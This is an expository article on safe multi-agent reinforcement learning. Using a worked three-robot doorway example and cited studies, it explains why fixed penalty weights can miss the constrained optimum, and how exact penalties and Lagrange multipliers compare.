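# Penalty terms and the constrained optimum in multi-agent learning

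## The constrained problem and the objective that is trained

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a warehouse robot, a drone or a traffic light controller. In cooperative tasks, the agents work towards a common result, such as emptying a shelf in the shortest time. Many of these tasks also have a safety limit, for example a cap on collisions. Most learning algorithms minimise a single number, however, so engineers often replace the limit with a penalty for violations, which they add to the task objective. The sum is easy to train on, but minimising it is a different problem from the original one and may have a different best solution.

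### What a team can and cannot do

A policy is a rule that maps an agent's observations so far to its next action, or to probabilities over its next actions. The joint policy, π, is the collection of all the agents' policies. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, describes the standard model of a cooperative team. At each step, all the agents act simultaneously, each using only local information. The environment changes in response to their combined actions, each agent receives a new observation, and the team receives one reward. The best joint policy is the one with the highest expected total reward among those the agents can carry out with each using only its own observations.

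That last condition prevents the team from producing many behaviours that a single controller could. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of two robots that push a box together. Communication takes time that the robots could spend pushing, so for long stretches each has only its own sensors to go by. A single controller with access to both robots could steer the left one according to what the right one's sensors pick up, but the left robot cannot do this on its own.

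When every agent observes the full state of the environment, most of this difficulty disappears. Amato explains that one can then compute the best combined action for each state as if there were a single controller, and give each agent its part. This generally doesn't work when agents see only part of the state. Bernstein and colleagues proved that finding the best joint policy over a finite number of steps is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, even with only two agents. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve this problem, and exact methods most likely need doubly exponential time in the worst case. By Amato's counting rule, an agent with two actions and two possible observations has roughly 256 policies over three steps and 65,536 over four. Three such agents have about 17 million joint policies over three steps and about 280 trillion over four.

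These restrictions apply when the team is at work. During training, often in a simulator, the algorithm may use much more information, including the full state, every agent's action and even the internal memory of each agent's network. This arrangement is usually centralised training with decentralised execution, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the dominant approach for cooperative teams. The trainer commonly uses a central critic, a network that takes in all this information and estimates how well the team will do from a given situation onwards. The training algorithm uses the estimate to adjust each agent's policy. After training, the critic is no longer used, and each agent acts on its own observations. Amato remarks that nobody seems to have defined the arrangement formally, and he includes any method that uses information in training which the agents will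 lack later. Centralised training helps with a safety limit because the trainer can add up the violations of the whole team, which a robot with a partial view usually cannot do, but it does not enlarge the set of policies that the team can execute.

### The constrained problem

Two quantities describe a joint policy. The task cost J(π) is the expected total, over one episode (a run of the task from start to finish), of whatever the team should keep small, such as time or energy. The violation V(π) is the expected total by which the team breaks the safety rule in an episode; in the simplest case it is a count of collisions. With d for the limit, the constrained problem is

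minimise J(π) over all joint policies π that the team can execute, subject to V(π) ≤ d.

Khan and Subramanian (2023), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs*, state the team problem in this form for agents with private observations. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) has the same structure, but the team maximises a shared reward instead of minimising a task cost, while keeping a shared safety cost within one budget per episode. The two objectives are equivalent when the reward is the negative of the task cost. The word "cost" can be confusing because much of the literature on safe learning uses it for the violation and scores the task by a reward.

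A joint policy is feasible if it respects the limit, and the constrained optimum is a feasible policy with the lowest task cost among all feasible policies. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) treats a solution that breaks the constraint as inadmissible, however well it scores on the task. *Co2PO* (2026) similarly evaluates policies by feasible return, which equals a policy's full return if its average violation is within the budget and zero otherwise.

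How strict the limit is depends on what the designer measures. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, review seven common formulations. One of the most popular is the average constraint, which limits the expected total violation and is the condition V(π) ≤ d above. As *Safe Score Matching* (2026) points out, even an optimal policy can satisfy this limit while individual runs break the underlying safety condition. For example, a limit of two expected collisions per episode allows both a team that has two collisions in every run and a team that has none in nine runs and twenty in the tenth.

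A hard constraint, by contrast, must hold at every time step. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, impose one on every agent in a team, arguing that real robots need zero violations, not just a low average number. One can write a hard constraint as an average constraint with a limit of zero, provided the measure of violation is never negative, because an expected total of zero then means that violations have probability zero. Zhang and colleagues make this conversion by counting only the positive part of the safety measure, so that a wide margin at one moment cannot offset a collision at another.

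### Three robots at a door

In an invented example, three robots must pass through a narrow door. The task cost is the number of minutes until all three are through. The episode ends after ten minutes, so a team that never crosses has a cost of 10. The violation is the number of contacts between robots, with a limit of 2 expected contacts per episode. The team has only three joint policies to choose from.

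| Joint policy | What the robots do | Task cost J | Expected contacts V | Feasible (V ≤ 2)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | All three head for the door at once | 4 | 6 | No |
| Orderly | They pass one after another | 9 | 2 | Yes |
| Stay | None of them tries the door | 10 | 0 | Yes |

"Rush" has by far the lowest task cost, but it is infeasible because it produces three times the permitted contacts. Of the two feasible policies, "orderly" has a task cost of 9 and "stay" has a task cost of 10, so "orderly" is the constrained optimum. "Orderly" uses the whole allowance of contacts and "stay" uses none, but this does not affect the choice because the constrained problem does not reward safety beyond the limit. A designer who wants fewer contacts has to lower d. If a hard constraint forbade all contact, "stay" would be the only feasible policy of the three and therefore the optimum, even with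 the same robots and door.

A single controller could beat "orderly" by drawing one random number before each episode, making all three robots rush with probability one third and otherwise keeping all three where they are. The expected number of contacts would be 6/3 = 2, just within the limit, and the expected task cost would be (4 + 10 + 10)/3 = 8. Robots that draw their own random numbers cannot copy this plan. If each rushes with probability one third, all three rush in one episode out of 27 and all three stay in eight out of 27. In the remaining two thirds of episodes, some robots rush while others stay, which never happens under the controller's plan.

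Better sensors would not fix this, because the agents lack a shared random signal. Khan and Subramanian explicitly exclude such a signal from their model by having each agent randomise independently of the others. In *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024) find that independence alone makes the constrained problem hard, even when every agent observes the full state. They call a joint policy of independent agents a product policy, because the probability of a combined action is the product of the agents' separate probabilities.

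This trouble arises only when the limit and the independence are combined. With full observation and no limit, a team always has a best joint policy that involves no randomness, so it doesn't need a shared signal. A single learner with an average limit may need to randomise, but it can do so freely, and its problem reduces to a linear programme, which standard methods solve in polynomial time. Chen and colleagues show that combining a limit with several independent agents adds quadratic equations that force the agents' choices to be independent. These equations make the problem highly non-convex, meaning roughly that a blend of two permitted solutions may not be permitted, as with "rush" and "stay" in the doorway. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for problems of that type.

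### From the problem to a training objective

The constrained problem has a cost and a condition, and a standard learning algorithm works on one number. That number, the one the algorithm actually minimises, is the training objective. Zhang and colleagues compare three ways of getting from the problem to something trainable:

- With a fixed penalty, the algorithm minimises the task cost plus β times a measure of the violation, where the designer sets the weight β before training and leaves it alone.
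- With a multiplier, the algorithm minimises J(π) + λ(V(π) − d), and it raises the weight λ while the violation is above the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, while the violation is below.
- With the epigraph form, the algorithm looks for the lowest ceiling z on the task cost for which some joint policy satisfies both J(π) ≤ z and the safety limit.

The fixed penalty is the simplest of these. It also discards the most information, because a weighted sum of cost and violation need not contain the limit d. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) compare the constrained problem of a single learner with its weighted sum and observe that no straightforward relation connects a weight to the level of violation that the resulting policy reaches. A designer may therefore know that two contacts are acceptable without knowing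 what β should be. They add that choosing the weights amounts to designing a new reward that has to encode every requirement at once.

### Two ways to miss the optimum

Any training objective has a global optimum, a policy with the lowest value among all those available. It may also have local optima, which are policies that no small change improves even though a better policy exists. Most training makes small changes to a neural network's parameters in directions that seem to lower the objective. A team can therefore fail to arrive at "orderly" either because "orderly" is not the global optimum or because training stops at a local optimum first.

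The first is a wrong objective. Suppose the penalty makes the training objective lower for "stay" than for "orderly". A perfect optimiser would then return "stay", and more computing power would only make that outcome more reliable. Zhang and colleagues make the general point that a penalty changes the original objective, so the resulting policy may not be optimal for the constrained problem. They say this at least partly explains why penalised teams left one robot behind in a simulated corridor.

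The second is a failed search. Suppose that "orderly" does have the lowest value of the training objective, and that training begins with robots that stay where they are. A small change might make one robot edge towards the door now and then. The other two have not yet learned to leave it room, so contacts increase, while the team gets through no sooner. The objective rises and the algorithm undoes the change. "Stay" is then a local optimum, and the team remains there although the objective is correct. A team can also get stuck in a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can improve the result by changing only its own behaviour. A lone learner does not face this problem.

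Ramirez and colleagues make much the same distinction when they compare the settings an engineer has to tune. A poor step size for updating a multiplier means "solving the right problem poorly", whereas a poor penalty weight means "solving the wrong problem altogether". They prefer constrained methods even though they concede that in non-convex problems these methods lose their guarantee of reaching the global optimum and may oscillate or diverge.

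The two failures can look identical, with three robots standing in front of a door, but their remedies have little in common. Longer training, new starting points or better exploration may fix a failed search, but they don't move the optimum of a wrong objective. The two faults can also occur together, and sometimes one hides the other. If the objective is lowest at "stay" but training stalls at "orderly", the team behaves as its designers intended, and longer training can then move it to "stay".

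## How a fixed penalty moves the optimum

In its simplest form, a fixed penalty replaces the constrained problem with

minimise J(π) + βV(π) over all joint policies π that the team can execute.

Researchers who study optimisation with several goals call this a weighted sum, with a weight β of zero or more. The objective does not include the limit d. Writing the penalty as β(V(π) − d) would not change the ranking of policies, because βd is the same for all of them. A team with a limit of two contacts therefore trains on the same objective as a team with a limit of five. The weighted sum also penalises contacts that the limit allows. Penalties that act only on violations above the limit do not, and Ramirez and colleagues leave these out of their critique.

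β sets an exchange rate between task cost and violations. In the doorway example, task cost is measured in minutes and violations in contacts, so β is the number of minutes of delay that count as much as one contact. If the designer records time in seconds instead, β must be 60 times as large to express the same exchange rate. A limit is easier to interpret because it has the same units as the quantity it restricts.

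### No weight selects "orderly"

The doorway has only three joint policies, so it is easy to compare their scores for every possible weight.

| Joint policy | Weighted sum | β = 0.25 | β = 1 | β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 4 + 6β | 5.5 | 10 | 13 |
| Orderly | 9 + 2β | 9.5 | 11 | 12 |
| Stay | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

"Rush" scores lower than "stay" when β is below 1, because 4 + 6β is then less than 10, and higher when β is above 1. "Orderly" never has the lowest score, because it scores lower than "stay" only when β is below 0.5 and lower than "rush" only when β is above 1.25. It comes closest at β = 1, where it scores 11 and the other two score 10.

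So no weight produces the constrained optimum. This is a shifted optimum, meaning that the best policy for the training objective is not a best policy for the constrained problem. With β below 1, the resulting policy breaks the limit. With β above 1, it respects the limit but leaves the robots in front of the door, at a task cost of 10 when 9 was possible. A designer who raises β in small steps would see the expected contacts drop from six to zero at once, and might wrongly conclude that the robots cannot cross within the limit.

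### The dent in the trade-off curve

A plot shows why "orderly" loses. With violation on the horizontal axis and task cost on the vertical axis, the joint policies are the points (0, 10) for "stay", (2, 9) for "orderly" and (6, 4) for "rush". All points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line with slope −β, and minimising the sum means sliding this line down as far as it will go while still touching a policy. "Orderly" lies above the straight line between "stay" and "rush", so the lowest line touches one of those two instead, whatever its slope. The same happens to any policy on a part of the trade-off curve that bulges upwards. *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* (2020) has the same picture for classifiers that trade accuracy against fairness.

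In the doorway example, the straight line from "stay" to "rush" has a cost of 8 at two contacts. "Orderly" also has two contacts but a cost of 9, so it lies above the line. With any fixed penalty per contact, either "stay" or "rush" therefore has a lower total than "orderly".

One can state this for any problem. Let v(d) be the lowest task cost that the team can reach with a violation of at most d, and let m(β) be the lowest weighted sum that any joint policy reaches at weight β. A policy within the limit has J(π) + βV(π) ≥ m(β) and V(π) ≤ d, so its task cost is at least m(β) − βd. Every weight thus gives a lower bound on v(d), and each bound is a straight line in d. The highest of these lines at each d trace out the convex envelope of the trade-off curve, which has the shape of a string pulled taut underneath it:

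v̂(d) = max over β ≥ 0 of [m(β) − βd].

A constrained optimum that uses its whole allowance minimises the weighted sum for some β exactly when v(d) = v̂(d). If v(d) is higher than v̂(d), the optimum doesn't minimise the sum for any β. In the doorway example, the maximum at d = 2 occurs at β = 1, where m(1) = 10, so v̂(2) = 10 − 2 = 8, while v(2) = 9. The weighted sum for "orderly" at β = 1 exceeds the minimum by the same one minute.

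The result depends on the particular numbers. If the robots could pass in order in 7 minutes, "orderly" would lie below the line from "stay" to "rush". Its score would be 7 + 2β, and it would be optimal for every β between 0.75 and 1.5. The objective has the same form in both cases, so a designer cannot tell from the form which case applies. The designer would need to know the scores of the good policies, but finding those policies is the purpose of training.

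A single controller can fill in the dent by randomising between "rush" and "stay" so that it averages two contacts and 8 minutes. Robots without a shared random signal cannot coordinate their choices in this way, so the dent can remain for a team.

Even so, a weighted sum always solves some constrained problem. Everett (1963) showed this in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* for arbitrary functions over arbitrary sets. If π minimises J + βV, any policy with no more violation than π must have at least as high a task cost, since otherwise its weighted sum would be lower. So π is the best policy for a limit equal to its own violation. "Rush" is optimal for a limit of six contacts and "stay" for a limit of zero. Everett called the method "fail-safe" for this reason, but he did not claim that it finds a solution to every problem. A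 designer who needs a limit of two may get a policy that is optimal for a limit of zero or six instead.

Experiments with a single learner show similar gaps. In Deep Sea Treasure, a small benchmark, a submarine trades fuel against the value of the treasure it finds, and deeper treasures are worth more. The version in *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) has ten best trade-offs. They form a concave front, so all those between the two ends lie below the straight line joining the ends. One of the comparison methods, RA, found only the two ends, as the geometry predicts for a weighted sum. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning with several objectives, a learner with 11 different weight settings also failed to recover the front of a concave version.

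Some of the points missing from that second result reflect a failed search rather than the objective. The study also tried Chebyshev scalarisation, which scores a policy by its worst weighted shortfall from an ideal point and can in theory reach the dented parts of the trade-off curve. It too ended with fewer solutions, because both learners failed to keep some good solutions they had found. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps a set of trade-offs in memory instead of a single score, missed only one point.

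### A proof in one variable

Three policies make a short list, and one might suspect that the trouble would go away if the team could choose from a continuous range. Ramirez and colleagues show that it need not. They take their example from two blog posts by Degrave and Korshunova. The first version of their paper, from 2025, had a second variable, which the revised version drops. The problem is

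minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, with x between 0 and π/2 and ε between 0 and 1.

We can think of x as boldness. As it increases, the task cost cos x falls from 1 to 0 and the violation sin x rises from 0 to 1. The best choice is therefore the largest x that keeps the violation within the limit ε, which is x* = arcsin ε. At this constrained optimum, the violation is exactly ε and the task cost is √(1 − ε²).

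With a fixed penalty weight β, the training objective is P(x) = cos x + β sin x. Its second derivative, −cos x − β sin x, is negative everywhere from 0 up to π/2, so the objective is strictly concave and its minimum is at an endpoint. The values there are P(0) = 1 and P(π/2) = β. If β is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where the violation is 1 and exceeds the limit. If β is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where there is no violation but the task cost is at its highest. At β = 1 the two endpoints tie. No value of β puts the minimum between the endpoints, although every point between them is the constrained optimum for some limit.

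Even the natural choice of weight, the true multiplier, does not make x* a minimum of P. This multiplier is the rate at which the best task cost falls as the limit loosens, and here it equals λ* = ε/√(1 − ε²). At this weight the slope of P at x* is zero, but P is shaped like an arch, so x* is its maximum.

With a limit of ε = 0.6, the constrained optimum has a task cost of 0.8, and the true multiplier is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. With β = 0.75, the training objective is 1 at x = 0, 0.75 at x = π/2 and 1.25 at the constrained optimum, which is its worst value. An algorithm that follows the slope downhill from just below the constrained optimum moves to x = 0, which is only a local optimum. From just above, it moves to x = π/2, the global optimum, where the violation is 1. A team can therefore fail in both ways on this curve, and better search would fix only the first failure, by moving training from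 a feasible answer to an infeasible one.

Ramirez and colleagues recover x* for every limit they test by using a multiplier that changes during training. They start from x = 0.5 and a multiplier of zero and run 1,000 iterations. The multiplier settles at λ*, but only because they damp its changes. Without damping, x either oscillates around the solution or stops at one of the ends. The example therefore also counts against a plain multiplier method, which weakens the case for simply replacing every fixed weight with an adjustable one.

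### When a correct weight exists

Fixed penalties work much better for convex problems. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph, as with a bowl. Suppose that the task cost and the violation are both convex functions of the quantities that training adjusts, that those quantities range over a convex set, and that the constrained optimum is regular enough for a true multiplier to exist. Ramirez and colleagues prove that a fixed weight equal to this multiplier then makes the constrained optimum a minimiser of the weighted sum. The slope of the weighted sum is zero there, as in the cosine example, but here the weighted sum is also convex, so a point with zero slope must be a minimum.

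For example, the minimum of (x − 3)² subject to x ≤ 1 is at x = 1, and the true multiplier is 4. The weighted sum (x − 3)² + 4x also has its minimum at x = 1. A weight of 2 would give x = 2, which breaks the limit, and a weight of 6 would give x = 0, which is lower than the limit requires. Each limit between 0 and 3 has a different correct weight, so a designer can reach the optimum for any of them by varying β.

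Even when the right weight exists, finding it requires knowing the true multiplier, which generally means solving the constrained problem or an equivalent one. Ramirez and colleagues add that convexity is rare in deep learning. Checking whether the weighted sum is convex near a solution often requires already having the solution.

A correct weight exists when the trade-off curve touches its envelope at d, which convex functions guarantee but are not necessary for. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that the weight may still be useless for single learners with average constraints, even though their curve does touch its envelope. In the paper's example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time at each of two monitoring sites, and otherwise as much time as possible at a base. It cannot stay at the base for two steps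 in a row, and from either site it can only remain or return to the base. Choosing between the permitted moves with equal probability splits the time into exact thirds, which is optimal.

We can instead replace the two requirements with fixed rewards for time at the sites, where time at the base has a reward of 1. If both site rewards are below 1, the best policy returns to the base at every other step, so it spends half its time at the two sites combined, less than the required two thirds. If one site's reward is above 1 and above the other's, the best policy stays at that site forever. The only other useful choice is to set both rewards to exactly 1, but then the agent earns the same reward everywhere, so every policy is optimal whether or not it meets the two requirements.

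The same tie occurs in the doorway example when a single controller can randomise. If it makes all the robots rush with probability p, its expected task cost is 10 − 6p and its expected number of contacts is 6p. At β = 1 the weighted sum is 10 for every p, so the plan that meets the limit exactly, with p = 1/3, scores no better than rushing every time. A weight that is correct in the sense of the convex theorem therefore guarantees less than a designer wants. The theorem ensures that the constrained optimum minimises the weighted sum, but plans that break the limit may minimise it too.

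### Twenty weights and twenty step sizes

Ramirez and colleagues use a small classification task to test how hard it is to find a usable weight in practice. The data are 400 points in a plane, in four clusters of 100, with two clusters per class. A straight line can separate the two classes perfectly. A linear model must minimize classification loss while assigning an average probability of at least 70% to class 0. Since only half the points belong to that class, the requirement conflicts with accuracy.

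They compare two methods over the same 20 numbers, zero and 19 values from 0.0001 to 100, a range of six orders of magnitude. In one set of runs the number is a fixed penalty weight. In the other it is the step size of a multiplier, which controls how strongly the multiplier reacts to the measured violation. Every run uses all the data at each of 10,000 iterations. A selection of their results shows the pattern:

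| Value tested | Fixed weight: average probability of class 0 | Fixed weight: accuracy | Multiplier step size: average probability of class 0 | Multiplier step size: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 49.96% | 99.75% | 59.56% | 96.25% |
| 0.00215 | 49.96% | 99.75% | 69.96% | 84.25% |
| 0.1 | 50.17% | 99.75% | 70.00% | 84.25% |
| 1 | 54.24% | 99.50% | 70.00% | 84.25% |
| 2.15 | 74.98% | 74.00% | 70.00% | 84.25% |
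| 4.6 | 88.89% | 50.25% | 70.00% | 84.25% |
| 100 | 99.50% | 50.00% | 70.00% | 84.25% |

None of the 20 fixed weights meets the target exactly. Up to a weight of 1, the requirement has little effect on the model, and from 4.6 upwards the model assigns nearly everything to class 0 and does no better than guessing. Only 2.15 gives a sensible compromise, and it overshoots to 75%. The multiplier comes within 0.1 percentage points of the target for 15 of the 20 step sizes. It fails at a step size of zero, where it never changes, and at the four smallest positive step sizes, where it changes too slowly to reach the target in time. On the training data, the successful multiplier runs reach 84% accuracy, against 74% for the best feasible fixed weight. The overshoot helps explain the difference, because assigning more than half of the points to class 0 lowers accuracy on a balanced data set.

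These figures come from the revised paper, which compares the two methods more cleanly than the first version did. In the first version, the requirement applied to the share of points that the model assigned to a class. That share does not change smoothly with the model, so the multiplier method included extra steps to handle this. In the revision, the requirement applies to an average probability, which does change smoothly, so the two methods solve the same problem and differ only in how they set the weight.

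The experiment does not rule out a correct fixed weight, and Ramirez and colleagues say in a footnote that a finer sweep might find one. One place to look is near 1.83, where the multiplier ends in nearly all the successful runs. This value lies between the tested weights of 1 and 2.15, and they do not report a run with the weight fixed there. Counting successes on a shared grid also somewhat favors the multiplier, because a weight and a step size are different kinds of quantity and there is no reason the same range should suit both. The experiment supports only the claim that the band of useful weights can be narrow enough for a reasonable search to miss, while useful step sizes span a factor of more than 10,000.

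Their other experiment measures how much training the search for a weight takes. They train a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits, with the requirement that at most half of its connections remain active. A weight of 0.001 leaves 84.5% of them active and a weight of 1 leaves 25.3%. They then repeatedly halve the interval between these weights on a logarithmic scale, training at each midpoint, and get 68.1%, 54.2%, 39.0%, 46.9% and finally 50.5%, which is within their tolerance of one percentage point. The search takes seven full training runs for one requirement. Accuracy on the training data stays between 99.96% and 100% throughout, so the search uses more computing time but causes no visible loss on the task. With several requirements the search becomes harder, since each weight affects how well the model meets all the other requirements, and adding a requirement usually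 means tuning every weight again.

### The case for penalties

Ramirez and colleagues respond to several arguments for fixed penalties. The most practical is that a weighted sum is convenient. It is an ordinary objective, so it works with standard optimisers and training schedules, and the designer needs no knowledge of constrained optimisation. They reply that a multiplier method is nearly as convenient, because each model update follows the same kind of weighted combination, the extra work is to store and adjust one number per constraint, and open-source libraries exist for the common deep learning frameworks. This is persuasive about computation but less so about the designer's effort, since they also admit that the remedies for oscillating multipliers add new settings to tune and that choosing the step size is still a burden.

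Another objection is that designers often do not know what limit to set. If the limit is too tight, no policy satisfies it, and if it is too loose, it has little effect. Ramirez and colleagues accept this, and point to methods that relax the limit when meeting it would sacrifice too much reward. They also defend explicit limits as a matter of accountability, because anyone can check whether the trained system meets a stated limit, whereas a penalty weight does not specify an acceptable level to check against.

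The strongest objection is that sometimes there is no threshold, and the designer just wants less of something. If each contact between robots leaves a scratch that takes two minutes to polish out, then β = 2 is the correct weight and the weighted sum is the intended problem. "Stay" would then be the right answer in that doorway, and a limit of two contacts would distort the problem. Ramirez and colleagues agree that penalties may be preferable when nobody can name a meaningful limit, and they restrict their recommendation to problems with explicit targets.

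Constraints are still useful when the designer has neither a fixed limit nor a fixed exchange rate and wants to see the possible trade-offs before choosing. Sweeping over penalty weights is a poor way to find them, because it misses policies in non-convex parts of the trade-off curve. *Gradient Based Biobjective Shape Optimization* (2019), which deals with the design of ceramic components, describes the weighted sum more favorably, as usually good enough for a rough first approximation of the curve. In the doorway example, that approximation would contain only "rush" and "stay". Solving the constrained problem with limits of zero, two and six contacts would return all three policies.

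## Which penalties leave the optimum in place

A penalty on only the excess above the limit is zero for all feasible policies, so unlike a weighted sum, it does not reward the team for being safer than the limit requires. How steeply the penalty rises at the limit determines whether the constrained optimum minimises the training objective.

### Smooth and exact penalties on one problem

Consider minimising (x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1. The unconstrained optimum is x = 2, and the constrained optimum is x = 1.

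A quadratic penalty squares the excess over the limit x ≤ 1, which gives the training objective (x − 2)² + ρ max(0, x − 1)². Above the limit, its slope is 2(x − 2) + 2ρ(x − 1), which is zero at x = 1 + 1/(1 + ρ). This value is greater than 1 for every finite ρ, so the minimizer violates the limit.

A linear penalty on the excess gives (x − 2)² + β max(0, x − 1). If β is below 2, the minimum is at x = 2 − β/2, which is still above the limit of 1. Once β reaches 2, the objective decreases until x = 1 and increases after that, so the minimum is at exactly 1. The table also includes the plain weighted sum (x − 2)² + βx for comparison.

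| Weight | Quadratic penalty on the excess | Linear penalty on the excess | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 1.10 | 1 | −2.5 |
| 99 | 1.01 | 1 | −47.5 |

The two excess penalties differ in how much they penalize very small violations. Moving from x = 1 to x = 1.01 lowers the task cost by about 0.02. The quadratic penalty for this move is 0.0001ρ, so the violation is worthwhile unless ρ is at least about 200. Smaller violations are worthwhile at even larger weights, because squaring shrinks the penalty much faster than the gain. The linear penalty is 0.01β, which outweighs the gain for any β of 2 or more. The linear penalty is therefore exact, meaning that a finite weight leaves the constrained optimum in place.

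The quadratic penalty is still popular because it is smooth, which suits standard optimisers. In *Sample-wise Constrained Learning via a Sequential Penalty Approach*, Lanzillotta, Albisani and colleagues (2026) deal with its bias by training in stages, increasing the penalty weight without bound and solving each stage more precisely than the last. Under standard assumptions, any point the stages converge to satisfies the constraints and the usual first-order conditions for an optimum. In a non-convex problem, such a point may still be worse than the constrained optimum.

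Large quadratic weights also slow training down. In the example, the curvature above the limit is 2 + 2ρ, so plain gradient descent is stable there only with a step size below 1/(1 + ρ). At ρ = 99 the step size must stay below 0.01, whereas without a penalty it could be almost 1. Lanzillotta and colleagues derive a number of steps that is sufficient for each stage, and this number grows with the weight for a similar reason.

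### How large an exact penalty must be

One inequality explains both results and also applies to teams. Let P(π) be the penalised quantity, which is zero for feasible policies and positive for infeasible ones, and let J* be the task cost of the constrained optimum. The constrained optimum minimises J + βP if no policy has a lower total. Feasible policies cannot, because their penalty is zero and their task cost is at least J*. For every infeasible policy we need

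β ≥ (J* − J(π)) / P(π).

The right-hand side is the task cost the team saves per unit of penalised violation. If this saving has a finite upper bound, the constrained optima are the only minimisers for every weight above that bound. In the example, the saving for an excess of e is 2 − e with the linear penalty, so it never exceeds 2. With the quadratic penalty, it is 2/e − 1, which grows without bound as e approaches 0.

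This argument does not need convexity. In the doorway example, a penalty on expected contacts above the limit of two gives "rush" a score of 4 + 4β, "orderly" 9 and "stay" 10. "Orderly" is therefore the best policy for every β above 1.25, although no weighted sum selects it. The dent in the trade-off curve does not matter because the two permitted contacts no longer add to the score of "orderly".

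The same change repairs the cosine example. With a limit of 0.6 on sin x, the objective cos x + β max(0, sin x − 0.6) has its global minimum at the constrained optimum for every β above 2. Training can still fail to find this minimum, because an exact penalty does not remove local optima. However large β is, the objective slopes down towards x = π/2 in a small region next to that endpoint, so an algorithm that starts there ends at a policy that breaks the limit.

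### Safe value functions

In reinforcement learning, designers often add a large penalty for failure and choose its size by rule of thumb. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove that, under certain conditions, a large enough penalty can replace a strict ban on failure. They consider a single controller that must never enter a set of failure states and maximises a discounted reward, in which later rewards count for less. They replace the ban with a penalty p for failing and show that there is a finite threshold p* such that, for every p above p*, however large, all optimal controllers of the penalised problem are safe and also optimal for the constrained problem.

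The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The environment is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result.
- The controller starts in a state from which it can avoid failure forever. Massiani and colleagues call the set of all such states the viability kernel.
- Once the controller leaves the viability kernel, it fails within some maximum time, which is the same for all states outside the kernel.
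- Rewards are bounded, and the designer accepts no risk of failure at all.

The maximum time to failure matters because the penalty is discounted. If a controller that is bound to fail could delay failure indefinitely, it could keep collecting rewards while the discounted penalty shrank to almost nothing.

One of the paper's examples is a robot on a shelf. The robot receives −1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, +1 per unit of time while it falls off the edge, and the penalty when it hits the ground. This badly designed reward makes jumping attractive. With the paper's shelf length, speed and discounting, the formula gives a threshold of about 4.4 if the fall takes one unit of time and about 39 if it takes three. Massiani and colleagues conclude that it is better to penalise the earliest sign of unavoidable failure. For a team of robots, this would mean penalising two robots as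 soon as they can no longer avoid each other, instead of when they collide.

The threshold also depends on the task reward. In a simplified satellite problem, any positive penalty is enough when the only reward is for reaching the target state. When the reward is for being near the right height at any speed, the penalty must be about 111 times the largest reward. Calculating the threshold requires information that is rarely available, such as the maximum time to failure, but a designer can at least choose a deliberately high penalty if the assumptions hold.

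These results do not hold for an average constraint that permits some risk. Massiani and colleagues give an example with a safe action and a tempting one that leads to failure, where the constrained optimum takes the tempting action with probability 0.1. This policy is optimal only when the penalty is exactly 10, and at that value every other probability of taking the tempting action is equally good, as with the weighted sums in the previous section.

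The proof also assumes that the controller can choose its action separately in every state. Neural networks share parameters between states, so changing the action in one state can change it in others. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty suffices for neural networks. Agents that see only part of the state cannot choose separately in every state either. The theorem therefore does not directly apply to teams, but the inequality above still applies to any joint policies the agents can execute.

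### A wider doorway, with and without noise

Suppose a builder widens the doorway so that the robots can pass in order in 7 minutes without contact. "Rush" still takes 4 minutes with six contacts, and the limit is still two expected contacts. With a fixed penalty β on every contact, "orderly" scores 7, "rush" scores 4 + 6β and "stay" still scores 10. "Orderly" is then optimal for every β above 0.5, including weights as large as 20 or 2,000.

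Now suppose the wheels sometimes slip, so the best crossing the robots can execute averages 0.5 contacts. Its score, 7 + 0.5β, is lower than that of "rush" when β is above about 0.55 and lower than that of "stay" when β is below 6. Above 6, "stay" has the lowest score, even though the crossing is well within the limit and takes three minutes less.

More generally, if the crossing has c contacts on average, it is optimal for β between 3/(6 − c) and 3/c.

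| Expected contacts in the orderly crossing | Weights for which it is optimal |
|---|---|
| 0 | above 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.51 to 30 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 to 6 |
| 1 | 0.6 to 3 |
| 2 | 0.75 to 1.5 |

The lower end hardly moves, but even a little noise creates an upper end, because a large weight has no effect on a policy with no contacts but multiplies every contact that the robots cannot avoid. At β = 20, the crossing scores 7 without noise and 17 with 0.5 contacts, against 10 for "stay". A weight tuned in a noise-free simulator could therefore stop the robots from crossing once the simulator includes slipping wheels.

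Training can also introduce noise. Many algorithms make the agents act partly at random so that they try new actions, and some score the policy with this randomness included. With β = 20, robots that would cross without contact after training may learn to stay put if random actions cause more than 0.15 contacts per crossing. Limited observations can have the same effect when a robot cannot see another approaching.

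Whether "stay" is a mistake depends on how much contact the designer allows. If none is allowed, the noisy crossing is infeasible and "stay" is the constrained optimum, which a large penalty correctly selects. Massiani and colleagues expect their result to extend to noisy environments when the controller can avoid failure regardless of the noise. When it cannot, they suggest limiting the risk of failure instead, and expect penalties for failure to make the resulting policies worse.

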